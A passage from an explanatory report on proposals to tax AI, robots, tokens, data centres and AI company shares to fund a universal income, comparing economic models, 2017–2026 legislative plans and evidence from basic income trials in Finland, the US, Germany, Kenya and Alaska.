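Even a consumption tax fails if the owners of AI reinvest nearly everything, or if AI systems control the money and use it to build more machines. For that more speculative case, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing AI's capital directly, which they compare to deciding how much of a growing tree to harvest. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%, and applies to the whole stock of capital, not just the year's gain. If $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year, the government takes $4.80, which is 24% of the growth.

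#### Computing, tokens and robots

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, are much more supportive of taxing capital from the start. They expect hardware to become the scarce input once machines can do every job. Software is easy to copy, but each copy needs chips to run on and often a robot to act through, so the owners of chips and robots would end up with nearly all income. Taxing that income and distributing the revenue equally would then greatly reduce inequality. In their model, a 50% tax halves the dollar gap between any two owners' capital incomes.

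For the same reason, they think a tax on tokens would stop working. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that an AI model reads and produces. A token tax might raise a lot at first, when a few companies own the best models, but AI software's share of income should shrink as the software becomes abundant.

Growiec and colleagues disagree with Korinek and Lockwood mostly because their models leave out different things. Growiec and colleagues measure inequality and assume that people will keep saving enough to build the machines. They don't calculate how much investment a high tax would prevent, and that lost investment is the main harm Korinek and Lockwood are trying to avoid. A government that cared only about equality could follow Growiec and colleagues, but Ellison also promises abundance, which requires the investment.

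Timing could explain some of these disagreements. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024) examine which taxes workers would vote for. They find that in the long run, workers would tax capital more heavily than labour to fund a partial basic income, but would lower the tax on capital while the machines are still being built.

#### Land and monopoly profits

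Land is in one respect better to tax than robots, because a tax cannot reduce the amount of land. If robots make building cheaper and landowners in crowded cities keep the savings, a land tax could recover some of that money without discouraging construction. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that all natural resources together earn less than 5% of income. In a $33 trillion economy, taxing away all of that income would give each American adult at most about $6,100 a year. The value of a plot is also hard to separate from the value of the building on it.

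Monopoly profits are attractive to tax for a similar reason. If an AI company would have built its model for a 10% return and earns 50%, the government can tax the extra 40% and the company will still build it. But the extra is hard to identify. Suppose ten companies each spend $100 million on a new model. Nine fail, and the tenth takes in $1.1 billion. Together the ten earned only 10%, although the winner alone appears to have made an enormous monopoly profit. If the government takes most of the winner's gain and gives the losers nothing, fewer companies will try next time.

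There may also be little monopoly profit to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that the owners of AI models can charge well above their costs, and illustrates this with a profit of a quarter of the value of automated office work. Without that assumption, competition drives lasting profit to zero, and robot and corporate taxes collect very little. The 80% fall in house prices that Ellison predicts would require builders and robot makers to compete away their profits, which then could not fund a high income. A consumption tax could still work, because it raises revenue whether the gains go to owners or customers.

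#### Owning the shares

A government could also own part of the AI companies and hand out the dividends. Growiec and colleagues favour one form of this, universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a stake. It is the only policy they compare that changes who owns the machines. They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would soon be as concentrated as before.

The government still has to get the shares. To buy them at the market price, it needs money up front, and a $1 trillion fund that paid out 5% a year would give each American adult $185 a year. Taking them without paying would amount to a wealth tax, and investors may fear that the government would do it again. Korinek and Lockwood nonetheless see public shareholding as good insurance, because nobody knows how much AI will change the economy. If the companies' earnings rose tenfold, the annual payment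 would rise to $1,850 without a new law. If they didn't, the government could presumably still tax wages.

### Defining a robot, and keeping it in the country

A levy per robot needs a legal definition of a robot, which is hard to write. A washing machine already replaces a person with a washboard, a robot arm without software is just a motor, and an accounting program may replace more people than either. Even with a definition, the laundry could halve its bill if it can replace its four robots with two larger ones that do the same work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing tokens, lists several alternatives, including a charge for layoffs and a tax on the number of calculations a computer performs. It rates the layoff charge as hard to audit, and a company could also avoid that charge by automating slowly and not replacing people who leave.

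Tokens are easier to count, because AI companies already bill for them, but the count is a poor measure of value. Solving a problem with half as many tokens would halve the tax, and a token used to design a drug would be taxed the same as one used to write a joke. Companies that run a free model on their own computers may not bill anyone. Taxing the price of the final service avoids most of these problems, which is another point in favour of VAT. An energy tax is also fairly simple, since power companies already meter electricity, although more efficient chips would gradually shrink the tax base.

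Michel's strongest practical objection is that a tax on computing adds up as companies pass it on to one another. An AI company pays the tax on its chips and charges a bank more, the bank charges the laundry more, and the laundry charges its customers more. Products that pass through many companies carry more tax than products made by one large company, for no good reason. Michel adds that the tax base is small. In one optimistic forecast, AI spending next year is $1.4 trillion, and even a 100% tax on that would not cover the current federal deficit. The small base is a good argument against relying on a computing tax now, but a weaker one against Ellison's plan, which assumes that machines will produce far more in the future.

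Profits can also leave the country. A data centre is hard to move once built, so a government can tax it for a while, but the next one can be built elsewhere. The right to use an AI model is easier to move. A company can register that right in a country with low taxes and charge its other branches for it, wherever the servers are. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* notes that tax treaties commonly limit the tax a country can withhold from such payments to between a few per cent and the mid-teens.

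This matters most for countries that use AI without owning it. When Bastani and colleagues assume that foreigners own the new machines, they find that European deficits grow even if governments hold public services at today's level. The owners take their income abroad and spend it there, so a European consumption tax misses them as well.

Governments could tax companies where their customers are. A laundry app that moves its headquarters to another country, for example, still serves the same customers. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public capital fund on their domestic sales. They also discuss requiring companies to buy permits before building robots or computing centres. Permits are harder to avoid than a tax on profits declared later. They would work best if the main countries agreed on them, but each country would have a reason to stay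 out of the agreement to attract builders.

The company that pays a robot tax may not bear its cost. If investors can earn 5% after tax anywhere in the world, a country that taxes robots will get fewer of them, until those that remain earn enough to cover the tax and still return 5%. People who cannot leave then bear the cost through lower wages or higher prices. Michel claims that 1% more capital per worker raises wages by about 3%, which looks far too high. In a standard model where capital gets a third of income, wages rise by about a third of 1%.

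The effect on wages would also weaken in the economy Ellison predicts. Investment raises pay today because people work with the machines it buys. If machines replaced people entirely, a shortage of machines would no longer lower wages much, though it would still make goods more expensive.

The people who receive the high income would also pay part of a consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood put consumption at about two thirds of national income, or $22 trillion in today's American economy. A 61% tax on that would raise the $13.5 trillion needed to pay every adult $50,000, but if prices rose by the full 61%, the $50,000 would buy only what $31,000 buys now. To preserve its value, the government would have to increase the payments and raise the tax rate to about 158%. In an economy twice the size, with the same share going to consumption, a 44% rate would be enough. That is about double the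 usual rate of VAT in Europe, and it would be added to the taxes that fund the rest of government.

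## Proposals and laws to tax automation

Ellison recommends replacing taxes on wages with a tax on machines, which no national government is known to have done. South Korea cut a tax break for automation equipment in 2017, and the European Parliament rejected a robot tax the same year. American politicians and AI executives have proposed many more plans since 2025, but most would raise far less than a universal high income would cost, and the money would go to something else.

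### South Korea and the European Parliament in 2017

South Korean companies that bought automation equipment could subtract 3% to 7% of its cost from their tax bill, depending on the company's size. In August 2017 the government proposed cutting this credit by up to two percentage points, or at most $2,000 on a $100,000 machine. South Korea still subsidised the equipment afterwards, though newspapers called the change the world's first robot tax.

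South Korean companies kept buying robots after the cut. According to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, the country's factories had 710 robots per 10,000 employees in 2017 and 1,012 in 2023. These figures don't show whether companies would have bought slightly more with the old credit. The cut was also too small to indicate much about the effects of a large tax.

The European proposal began in May 2016 with a draft report by Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg. According to Project Syndicate's *Robotization Without Taxation?*, the draft suggested that companies might have to report how much robotics contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figures for taxes and social security contributions. This measure is close to Ellison's tax base, and companies would have had the same trouble calculating it.

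In February 2017 the Parliament passed a resolution on robots by 396 votes to 123, but left out the tax. Hot Air's *If a robot takes your job, should it pay your taxes too?* (2017) describes the decision as a rejection of taxing robots to pay for social insurance. Members also dropped a request that governments consider a basic income. Even if the resolution had backed the tax, it would not have created one, because it was not a law and EU tax laws need the agreement of every member government.

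Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates endorsed a robot tax that same week. *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* (Morris, 2017) quotes him saying that if a robot replaces a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work, the government should tax the robot "at a similar level". Ellison proposed much the same tax nine years later, but he would give the money to everyone as income, whereas Gates wanted to spend it on retraining people for jobs such as teaching and health care.

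### Bills and plans in the US Congress

In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, published Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), which recommends a robot tax on large corporations. The report lists Ellison among the very rich people investing in machines to replace workers, a year before he called for a similar tax. The money would go to workers harmed by AI, but the report gives no tax rate and doesn't define a robot. Its main estimate is that machines could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, which the staff based on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines could do. Sanders promised a robot tax bill, "Not tomorrow, but we will", according to Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI* (2025).

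The bill Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026 would tax shares instead of robots, requiring the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year at first. That is 5% of the fund, or $350 billion, divided among about 340 million people. To pay each adult $50,000 a year at the same 5%, the fund would need $270 trillion, nearly 39 times as much.

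Even the first $1,000 may be hard to pay in cash, since many AI companies don't yet make a profit. The fund could sell 5% of its shares each year, but its value would shrink unless the remaining shares rose by slightly more than 5% a year. Sanders's office points out that the companies would bear any losses, not the government. The public would still be affected, because a 5% dividend would halve if share prices halved.

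Oracle would probably have to pay the tax. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the bill applies to companies with more than $200 million in revenue from AI, including from data centres and computing infrastructure. A company with other business would have 90 days to split off its AI operations. Oracle would therefore have to separate most of its fastest-growing business from its older software and give the public half of the business it split off.

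Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy also quotes, objects that a government can't be neutral towards companies it partly owns, because it also buys from, taxes and investigates them. He adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from natural resources they already controlled. Sanders replies that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public already has a claim on them.

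Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a different bill on 6 August. It would charge companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them the higher of two amounts. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* puts the starting rates at 2% of the value of the tokens a company processes and 3% of its AI sales. Both rates would rise once unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, passed 5%.

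The money would pay for jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure, with at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance and paid leave. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar called a small basic income for everyone "dystopic" and said Americans want to contribute. Economists generally consider a higher tax on profits less wasteful than a tax on AI, but Casar chose the AI tax because profits may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

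The tax would raise little at its starting rates. If companies sold $1 trillion of AI services a year, a 3% tax would raise $30 billion. At $75,000 a job, including insurance, that would pay for 400,000 jobs, or about a quarter of 1% of the American workforce. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of workers, and will be badly needed if it is right, as quoted by Rep. Greg Casar's office in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

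The bill would tax a company that runs a free model on its own computers only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. This use is easy enough to show when a company fires its call-centre staff, but much harder when it cuts jobs gradually.

Other Democrats want to tax data centres. In an article dated 27 May and reproduced in *Warren for TIME* (Warren, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on the energy the centres use. Larger centres would pay more, but Warren gave no rate. Her plan also includes a wealth tax and higher taxes on companies and capital gains. The money would pay for universal health care, free education, guaranteed jobs and better unemployment insurance.

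Senator Ron Wyden proposed taxing the revenue of data-centre operators instead. His plan, set out in a Senate Finance Committee (2026) white paper, would also stop companies from immediately deducting the full cost of equipment for new data centres. Becker (2026), in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, reports a tax rate in the low single digits. At 3%, Oracle would owe up to $222 million on last summer's quarterly cloud infrastructure revenue of $7.4 billion, depending on how much came from US data centres. Senator Mark Warner would limit the same deduction but, as the Tax Foundation notes, keep it for buildings that meet a high environmental standard.

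Republicans have been more cautious. Senator Mike Rounds told Fulton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*, that taxing AI would slow its development in America and push it abroad. But Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of the AI companies, called the effort to tax them "not bad". Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass with Republicans in control.

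U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) records that the House sent Casar's bill to two committees. The bill had three co-sponsors in late August. There was no known vote on his bill or Sanders's by early December, and both will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

### AI executives and a British minister

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3% tax on the revenue that AI companies earn when people use their models. He said the tax was against his own economic interest but a "reasonable solution to the problem", according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. He did not specify how the government would redistribute the money. If that revenue were $1 trillion a year, the tax would raise about $110 for each American adult.

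Leddy reports that OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would own a stake in AI, and that Anthropic has also called for national funds. Sam Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should own part of the AI companies, but he did not commit OpenAI to giving up half its shares. Altman used to favour a universal basic income. He has since come to prefer "collective ownership", according to *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*, Slashdot's summary of a Washington Post article.

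Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, has come closer to Ellison's combination of a tax and an income. In January 2026 he said that workers in industries displaced by AI would need "some sort of UBI" (universal basic income) and lifelong retraining. He had previously suggested a tax on technology companies to pay for it, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*. He named no rate, and his remarks were about helping workers who lose their jobs rather than making everyone rich.

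### Gates's essay and Etzioni's reply

On 26 August 2026 Gates returned to the subject in a long essay that called for new national and international institutions, a tax on tokens and robots, and a category of "Human Reserved" jobs that machines would not be allowed to take. An abridged version appears in *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*. Gates expects robots to start competing with people in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. He gives the example of a worker paid $20 an hour who loses a job to a robot that costs $10 an hour.

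Gates argues that a company pays payroll tax when it hires a person but can usually deduct the whole cost of a robot at once. His tax would correct this imbalance, slow the loss of jobs a little, and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. It would not apply to uses such as making medicine and education cheaper. Gates concedes that the tax is inefficient but thinks a country growing rich from AI can accept some waste to keep people employed.

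Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and the first head of the Allen Institute for AI, replied in GeekWire that Gates had identified the right problem but that most of his solutions were wrong. Etzioni would adopt the robot tax "tomorrow", for the reason Gates gives. He rejects Gates's other two proposals, new institutions and reserved jobs, and would also drop the tax on tokens.

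Etzioni argues that new institutions would take years to build, and Gates himself says there is no time to lose. Etzioni cites the United Nations as a warning about international bureaucracy. American agencies can already act. The Food and Drug Administration can rule on AI that diagnoses patients, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue fraud. This argument is convincing for problems inside one country, but it doesn't address Gates's worry about dangerous models that cross borders, which no American regulator can handle alone.

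Etzioni calls Human Reserved Gates's best idea but also his most privileged one. He accepts that some moments need a person, such as telling a patient about an incurable disease. But he objects to protecting jobs merely because the workers would struggle to find others, since that raises the price of the service and saves the jobs only for a while. Care work is already short of workers. Home care aides in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, and the government expects about 765,000 openings a year through 2034. Etzioni says that if only humans may do the work, the families who can pay the most will get the workers.

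Etzioni would rather pay for enough aides to cover the hours when a person is needed and leave the other hours to machines. His example is ElliQ, an AI companion that talks to an 85-year-old woman living alone and reminds her to drink and move. He discloses that he sits on ElliQ's board, which gives him an interest in this answer.

He told Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, "You tax what you want less of." He has three objections to the token tax. First, tokens measure how much a machine writes, not how many people it replaces, so a class learning calculus with an AI tutor could use more of them than a program that replaces a 40-person call centre. Second, their price is falling fast. A million tokens from a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost $20 in November 2022 and seven cents by October 2024. Third,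 people can run models on their own laptops or on foreign servers, so a tax on American tokens would make Chinese models look cheaper.

The point about prices is weaker than it looks, because total sales still more than triple if the price falls 280-fold but people use 1,000 times as many tokens. Casar's bill also taxes a company's AI revenue instead when that produces a higher tax, so companies can't avoid the tax by changing how they count tokens. The objection about foreign models is harder to answer, though it applies less to the robot tax because robots can't be downloaded.

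Etzioni would rather Congress taxed labour and capital equally and spent the proceeds on retraining and on topping up the pay of people who move to lower-paid jobs. For example, someone who lost a $60,000 job and took one at $40,000 might get half the difference, or $10,000 a year. These top-ups would cost far less than paying everyone, but they would help only people who find another job, and few would if machines did nearly all work.

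The International Federation of Robotics rejects even the part Etzioni likes. According to Manufacturing Dive, it has called the robot tax a solution to "a problem that does not exist", arguing that robots raise productivity and so create jobs. The federation's members sell robots, which gives it an interest in opposing the tax, but its argument fits many earlier waves of automation.

### The plans compared

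| Plan | What it would tax | Rate | Use of the money | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellison, October 2026 | Value produced by robots | None given | High income for everyone | Keynote |
| Sanders, October 2025 | Large companies' automation | None given | Workers harmed by AI | Staff report |
| Sanders, June 2026 | Shares in large AI companies | 50%, once | Payments to everyone and public services | Senate bill |
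| Warren, May 2026 | Data centres' energy, wealth, profits and capital gains | None given | Health care, education, jobs, unemployment insurance | Article |
| Wyden, August 2026 | Data-centre revenue | Low single digits | Affected workers and communities | White paper |
| Casar, August 2026 | Tokens or AI sales | 2% or 3% at first | Public jobs and training | House bill |
| Amodei | Revenue from use of AI models | 3% | Redistribution | Suggestion |
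| OpenAI, 2026 | No tax specified; public stake in AI | None given | Sharing AI's gains | Policy proposal |
| Gates, August 2026 | Tokens and robots | None given | Retraining and safety net | Essay |
| Stockwood, by January 2026 | Technology companies | None given | Basic income | Minister's remarks |

Ellison wants by far the largest payment, and only Sanders has put payments to everyone into a bill. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel criticize politicians for debating which tax to choose before settling what it is for. A tax meant to protect jobs works if companies buy fewer robots, but the government would then collect too little to pay everyone an income.

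### Whether the executives mean it

Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, called Musk's support for a universal high income "a marketing tactic" in the Washington Post article. He thinks Musk wants to avoid angering people while selling technology that could put many of them out of work. Jesse Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, called the support "a nice surprise", but said the only way to pay for such an income is a very heavy tax on the people who own the machines. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg that people may refuse to pay once they know they are the winners.

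There is also a good case that some of them are sincere. Amodei named a rate for a tax on his own company's sales, and Altman began helping to pay for cash experiments in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, says his company would pay a 10% tax on its use of AI tokens. They could also sincerely want a tax out of self-interest. Amodei has told other billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

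Support for a specific bill would be better evidence than support for the general idea. When Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they backed the proposed taxes or public ownership plans, neither company answered. Ellison did not endorse any bill in his keynote, though bills to tax AI companies were already before both houses of Congress.

Americans were divided over basic income in older polls. In 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 45% favoured and 54% opposed a federal payment of about $1,000 a month to all adult citizens, whether or not they work. In autumn 2017 Gallup found that 48% supported a basic income to help people who lose their jobs because of AI. Neither question was about a high income, and both polls took place before most people had used a chatbot. Among supporters in the Gallup poll, 80% wanted companies that benefit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund the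 basic income, but only 46% were willing to pay higher taxes themselves. A tax on machines may therefore be more popular with voters than the consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood recommend.

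## Experiments with unconditional cash

Since 1968, researchers have given people money without requiring them to work, mainly to find out whether they would work less. Nobody has tested an income as large as the one Ellison describes. The most reliable studies are randomised trials, which assign people by chance to a payment or a comparison group, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the payment. The table lists four of these trials, starting with the one least like a universal high income.

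| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Length | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month | 2 years | About 173,000 other unemployed people |
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 2,000 similar people on $50 a month |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people aged 21 to 40, living alone on low to middling incomes | €1,200 a month | 3 years | About 1,580 similar people |
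| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 44 poor villages | About $22.50 a month | 12 years | 100 similar villages |

### Payments to scattered individuals

The Finnish recipients were hardly any richer than before, because the €560 replaced an unemployment benefit of about the same size. But they no longer had to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. In the first year they worked no more than the comparison group. In the second they worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. The government had meanwhile tightened the rules for unemployment benefit, which affected the two groups unequally, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the basic income. In a survey, recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group, and reported less stress. However, only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group responded,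 and they may not have been typical.

The trial in Texas and Illinois, run by the non-profit OpenResearch, gave people $1,000 a month, which raised their average household income of about $29,900 by 40%. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) estimates that recipients' other income was $1,800 a year lower than the control group's, and that their households' other income was $3,200 lower. Since recipients got $11,400 a year more than the control group, each extra dollar reduced the household's other income by about 28 cents. The first version of the paper put the loss at 21 cents or more, according to the blog post *On the UBI Paper*.

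Recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the control group's 30.3 hours, and their partners cut back by about as much. The share of recipients with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower. That figure combines surveys with employers' reports to the two states, which show a larger drop than the surveys do. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* gives a smaller gap at the end of the programme, 72% of recipients against 74% of the control group, which is close to the survey result.

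Recipients used the extra time mostly for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, although some supporters of basic income expect people with a financial cushion to wait for a better job. The researchers could rule out an average pay rise of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but the number who started one did not rise significantly.

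CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* gives a more hopeful reading. It reports that people in their twenties worked a little under two hours a week less and replaced most of that time with education, while those aged 30 to 40 worked as much as before. Vivalt and colleagues also found that younger people reduced their work more, but they treat the result as exploratory. The increase in education was generally not statistically significant, and researchers who compare many subgroups will find some differences by chance.

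The money made people happier for about a year. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large early improvements in stress and in people's ability to afford food, but both faded. Physical health did not improve over the three years, though recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often. Their average age was 30, and three years is a short time to improve the health of people that young.

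The happiness may have faded for several reasons. People may have got used to the money. It also became less important to them, because average household income in the control group had risen to about $48,000 as the economy recovered from the pandemic, and $12,000 is only 25% of that. Inflation also took away about 15% of the payment's purchasing power. A universal high income that kept pace with prices would avoid that loss, but people could still get used to it.

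Recipients seem to have moved back towards work after the payments stopped. In the employers' reports, the gap in employment and earnings was smaller after the programme than during it, and no longer statistically significant. Bartik, Broockman and colleagues set out in *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”* how they will measure the effects up to March 2026.

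#### Other American trials

Most other recent American trials were smaller and shorter. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted at least 122 trials between 2017 and 2025 that paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomised trials that published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people with a job by 0.8 percentage points on average. That average is a poor guide if it weights all trials equally, regardless of size, because chance affects the results of small trials far more.

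*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". It reports that full-time work rose substantially among participants in nearly 60% of programmes. But some of its evidence comes from studies without random assignment and from participants' own accounts. Without a control group, a rise in employment can be wrongly credited to the cash. In OpenResearch's study, employment rose from 58% to 72% among recipients, but it also rose from 59% to 74% in the control group.

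Landry (2024) finds little evidence that payments lasting nine to 36 months lead people to create valuable businesses or return to education. Those results count against the idea that temporary payments lift people permanently out of poverty, but are less relevant to Ellison's plan, in which the payments never stop.

Older experiments suggest that people may cut back on work more than most recent trials imply. In the late 1960s and 1970s, governments tested a negative income tax on families in New Jersey, Gary, Seattle, Denver and Winnipeg. Textbooks came to describe the reduction in work as small, except in Seattle and Denver. The economists Chris and Craig Riddell have reanalysed the data for two-parent families and recovered paper records from the archives in Winnipeg, which increased the sample there by 65%, to 821 couples. *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's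 basic income experiments* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they found work fell far more than economists had believed. They also found that couples became happier with their marriages and that divorces did not surge, contrary to a famous result from Seattle and Denver that had turned politicians against the idea.

Payments under a negative income tax shrink as people earn more, so they discourage work more than the extra money alone would. A universal income does not shrink this way, so it should reduce work less than a negative income tax that leaves people equally well off.

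#### The German pilot

The German payment was larger relative to recipients' existing income. They had net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, according to Frankfurt School, so the €1,200 payment raised their income by between 46% and 109%. It was also enough for a careful person to live on without a job. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* notes that about 140,000 private donors paid for the study.

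Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, found that unconditional cash had no effect on employment. They also found a small shift to part-time work, which could be due to chance, and slightly more people in training or education. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, report better mental health and greater satisfaction with life. Recipients gave nearly 8% of the money to charity, family or friends.

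But the trial was too small to rule out a modest fall in work. Sinar Daily's *Universal basic income does not stop people working* gives 107 recipients and 1,580 people in the control group, so the researchers probably left some of the 122 recipients out of the comparison. If the standard deviation of participants' working hours was 12 hours a week, the margin of error would be about 2.3 hours either way, before any statistical adjustment. A drop of 1.3 hours, as in Texas and Illinois, could easily go undetected. Recipients also knew that the money would end in May 2024, so giving up a good job for three years of payments would have been risky.

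### Payments to whole communities

When everyone in a place gets money, they spend much of it at one another's shops, so local wages and prices can change. The long-term Kenyan trial is the best experiment on giving money to everyone in a place. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* reports a sample of 14,474 households in 295 villages. Some villages got the twelve-year income, some got the same monthly payment for two years, some got a lump sum of about $500 per adult, and the rest got nothing.

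Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Basic Income* that after two years, villages with a basic income had more businesses with higher profits. People worked as much in total as before, but less for employers and more for themselves. In a survey during the pandemic, recipients were also modestly less likely to be hungry, ill or depressed.

The lump sums helped business the most. According to OPB's *It’s one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), people who received them opened more businesses and earned more from them than people expecting monthly payments totaling $3,240 over twelve years. A $500 lump sum is enough to buy a $300 sewing machine immediately, while someone receiving $22.50 a month would have to save for more than a year.

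Kenya is a poor guide to how much Americans would work. Cash can lead a poor farmer to work more by paying for the tools of a new trade. A review of 72 cash programmes in poorer countries found that people worked more, earned more and felt better, according to its abstract, which is reproduced in Knight (2026), *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*. Few Americans are unemployed because they lack equipment, and recipients in Texas and Illinois worked less.

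The evidence from Kenya is more useful for testing Musk's claim that cheques need not cause inflation. Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) studied an earlier programme that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in an area with 653 villages. In the randomly selected villages, about a third of households were poor enough to qualify, and all of them received the money. The payments came to more than 15% of the local economy's yearly output, yet prices rose by only about 0.1%. Each dollar raised local output by roughly $2.50, and neighbours who received nothing also became better off.

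Local businesses could meet the extra demand because many had capacity to spare. If a village mill stands idle half the day, its owner can grind twice as much maize without buying another. Donors abroad also paid for the programme, so nobody in the area had to spend less to fund it. In Ellison's plan, the owners of the machines would pay, leaving them less to spend or invest. San Francisco would also still have few spare flats, even if robots had plenty of spare capacity. The evidence on prices from the twelve-year trial is weaker. *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* quotes the paper by Banerjee and colleagues, who could not detect a change in nearby markets but could not rule out a meaningful one.

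#### Alaska's dividend

Alaska provides the best evidence on a universal, permanent payment in a rich country. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The 2019 dividend was $1,606, as Vivalt and colleagues note, so a family of four got $6,424.

Alaska did not choose recipients at random, so Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared it with a weighted average of other states, chosen so that its employment tracked Alaska's before 1982. After the dividend began, the share of Alaskans with a job stayed about the same as in the comparison, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that some people wanted to work less, but that the extra spending created jobs for others, such as waiters and shop assistants.

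That offset could not work in the same way if machines did the work of waiters and salespeople. The $1,606 dividend is also too small to live on. People who keep their jobs while receiving it might well quit if they received $50,000, which is 31 times as much.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has shared its casino profits among its members since 1996, and in the early years each adult got about $4,000 a year. Randall Akee and colleagues (2010) found that parents did not work less and that children from the poorest families stayed in school about a year longer. Corinth and Mayhew classify such payments, like Alaska's, as permanent policies rather than pilots. Prochazka (2026) mentions in *How basic income became impossible to ignore* that a sovereign state now pays a recurring income too. That state, the Marshall Islands, began paying its citizens about $200 a quarter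 in late 2025.

### Lottery winners

People who win a lottery can receive as much as a universal high income would provide, and they keep it for life. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, covers a large sample of Swedish lottery players. Winners' earnings fell immediately and stayed lower, but the drop was modest. The researchers estimate that winning reduces lifetime earnings by 17% of the prize for a winner aged 20 and by 4% for one aged 60, who has fewer working years left.

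Americans seem to respond more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) finds that an extra dollar of unearned income in a given period reduces a household's earnings by about 50 cents. An early version, quoted by the economist Greg Mankiw in the blog post *Income effects on labor supply* (2021), concludes that a universal basic income would have "a large effect on earnings and tax rates".

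The American and Swedish figures are not directly comparable, because a lottery prize is a lump sum and economists have to decide how much of it counts as income each year. For example, if someone wins $1 million and spreads it over 40 years, the prize provides $25,000 a year. If the winner then earns $12,500 a year less, earnings fall by 50 cents per dollar of prize income. If the winner spreads the prize over 20 years instead, the same drop in earnings is 25 cents per dollar. When Vivalt and colleagues compared several lottery studies using Golosov and colleagues' method, the results resembled their own estimates for people who spend each payment as it arrives.

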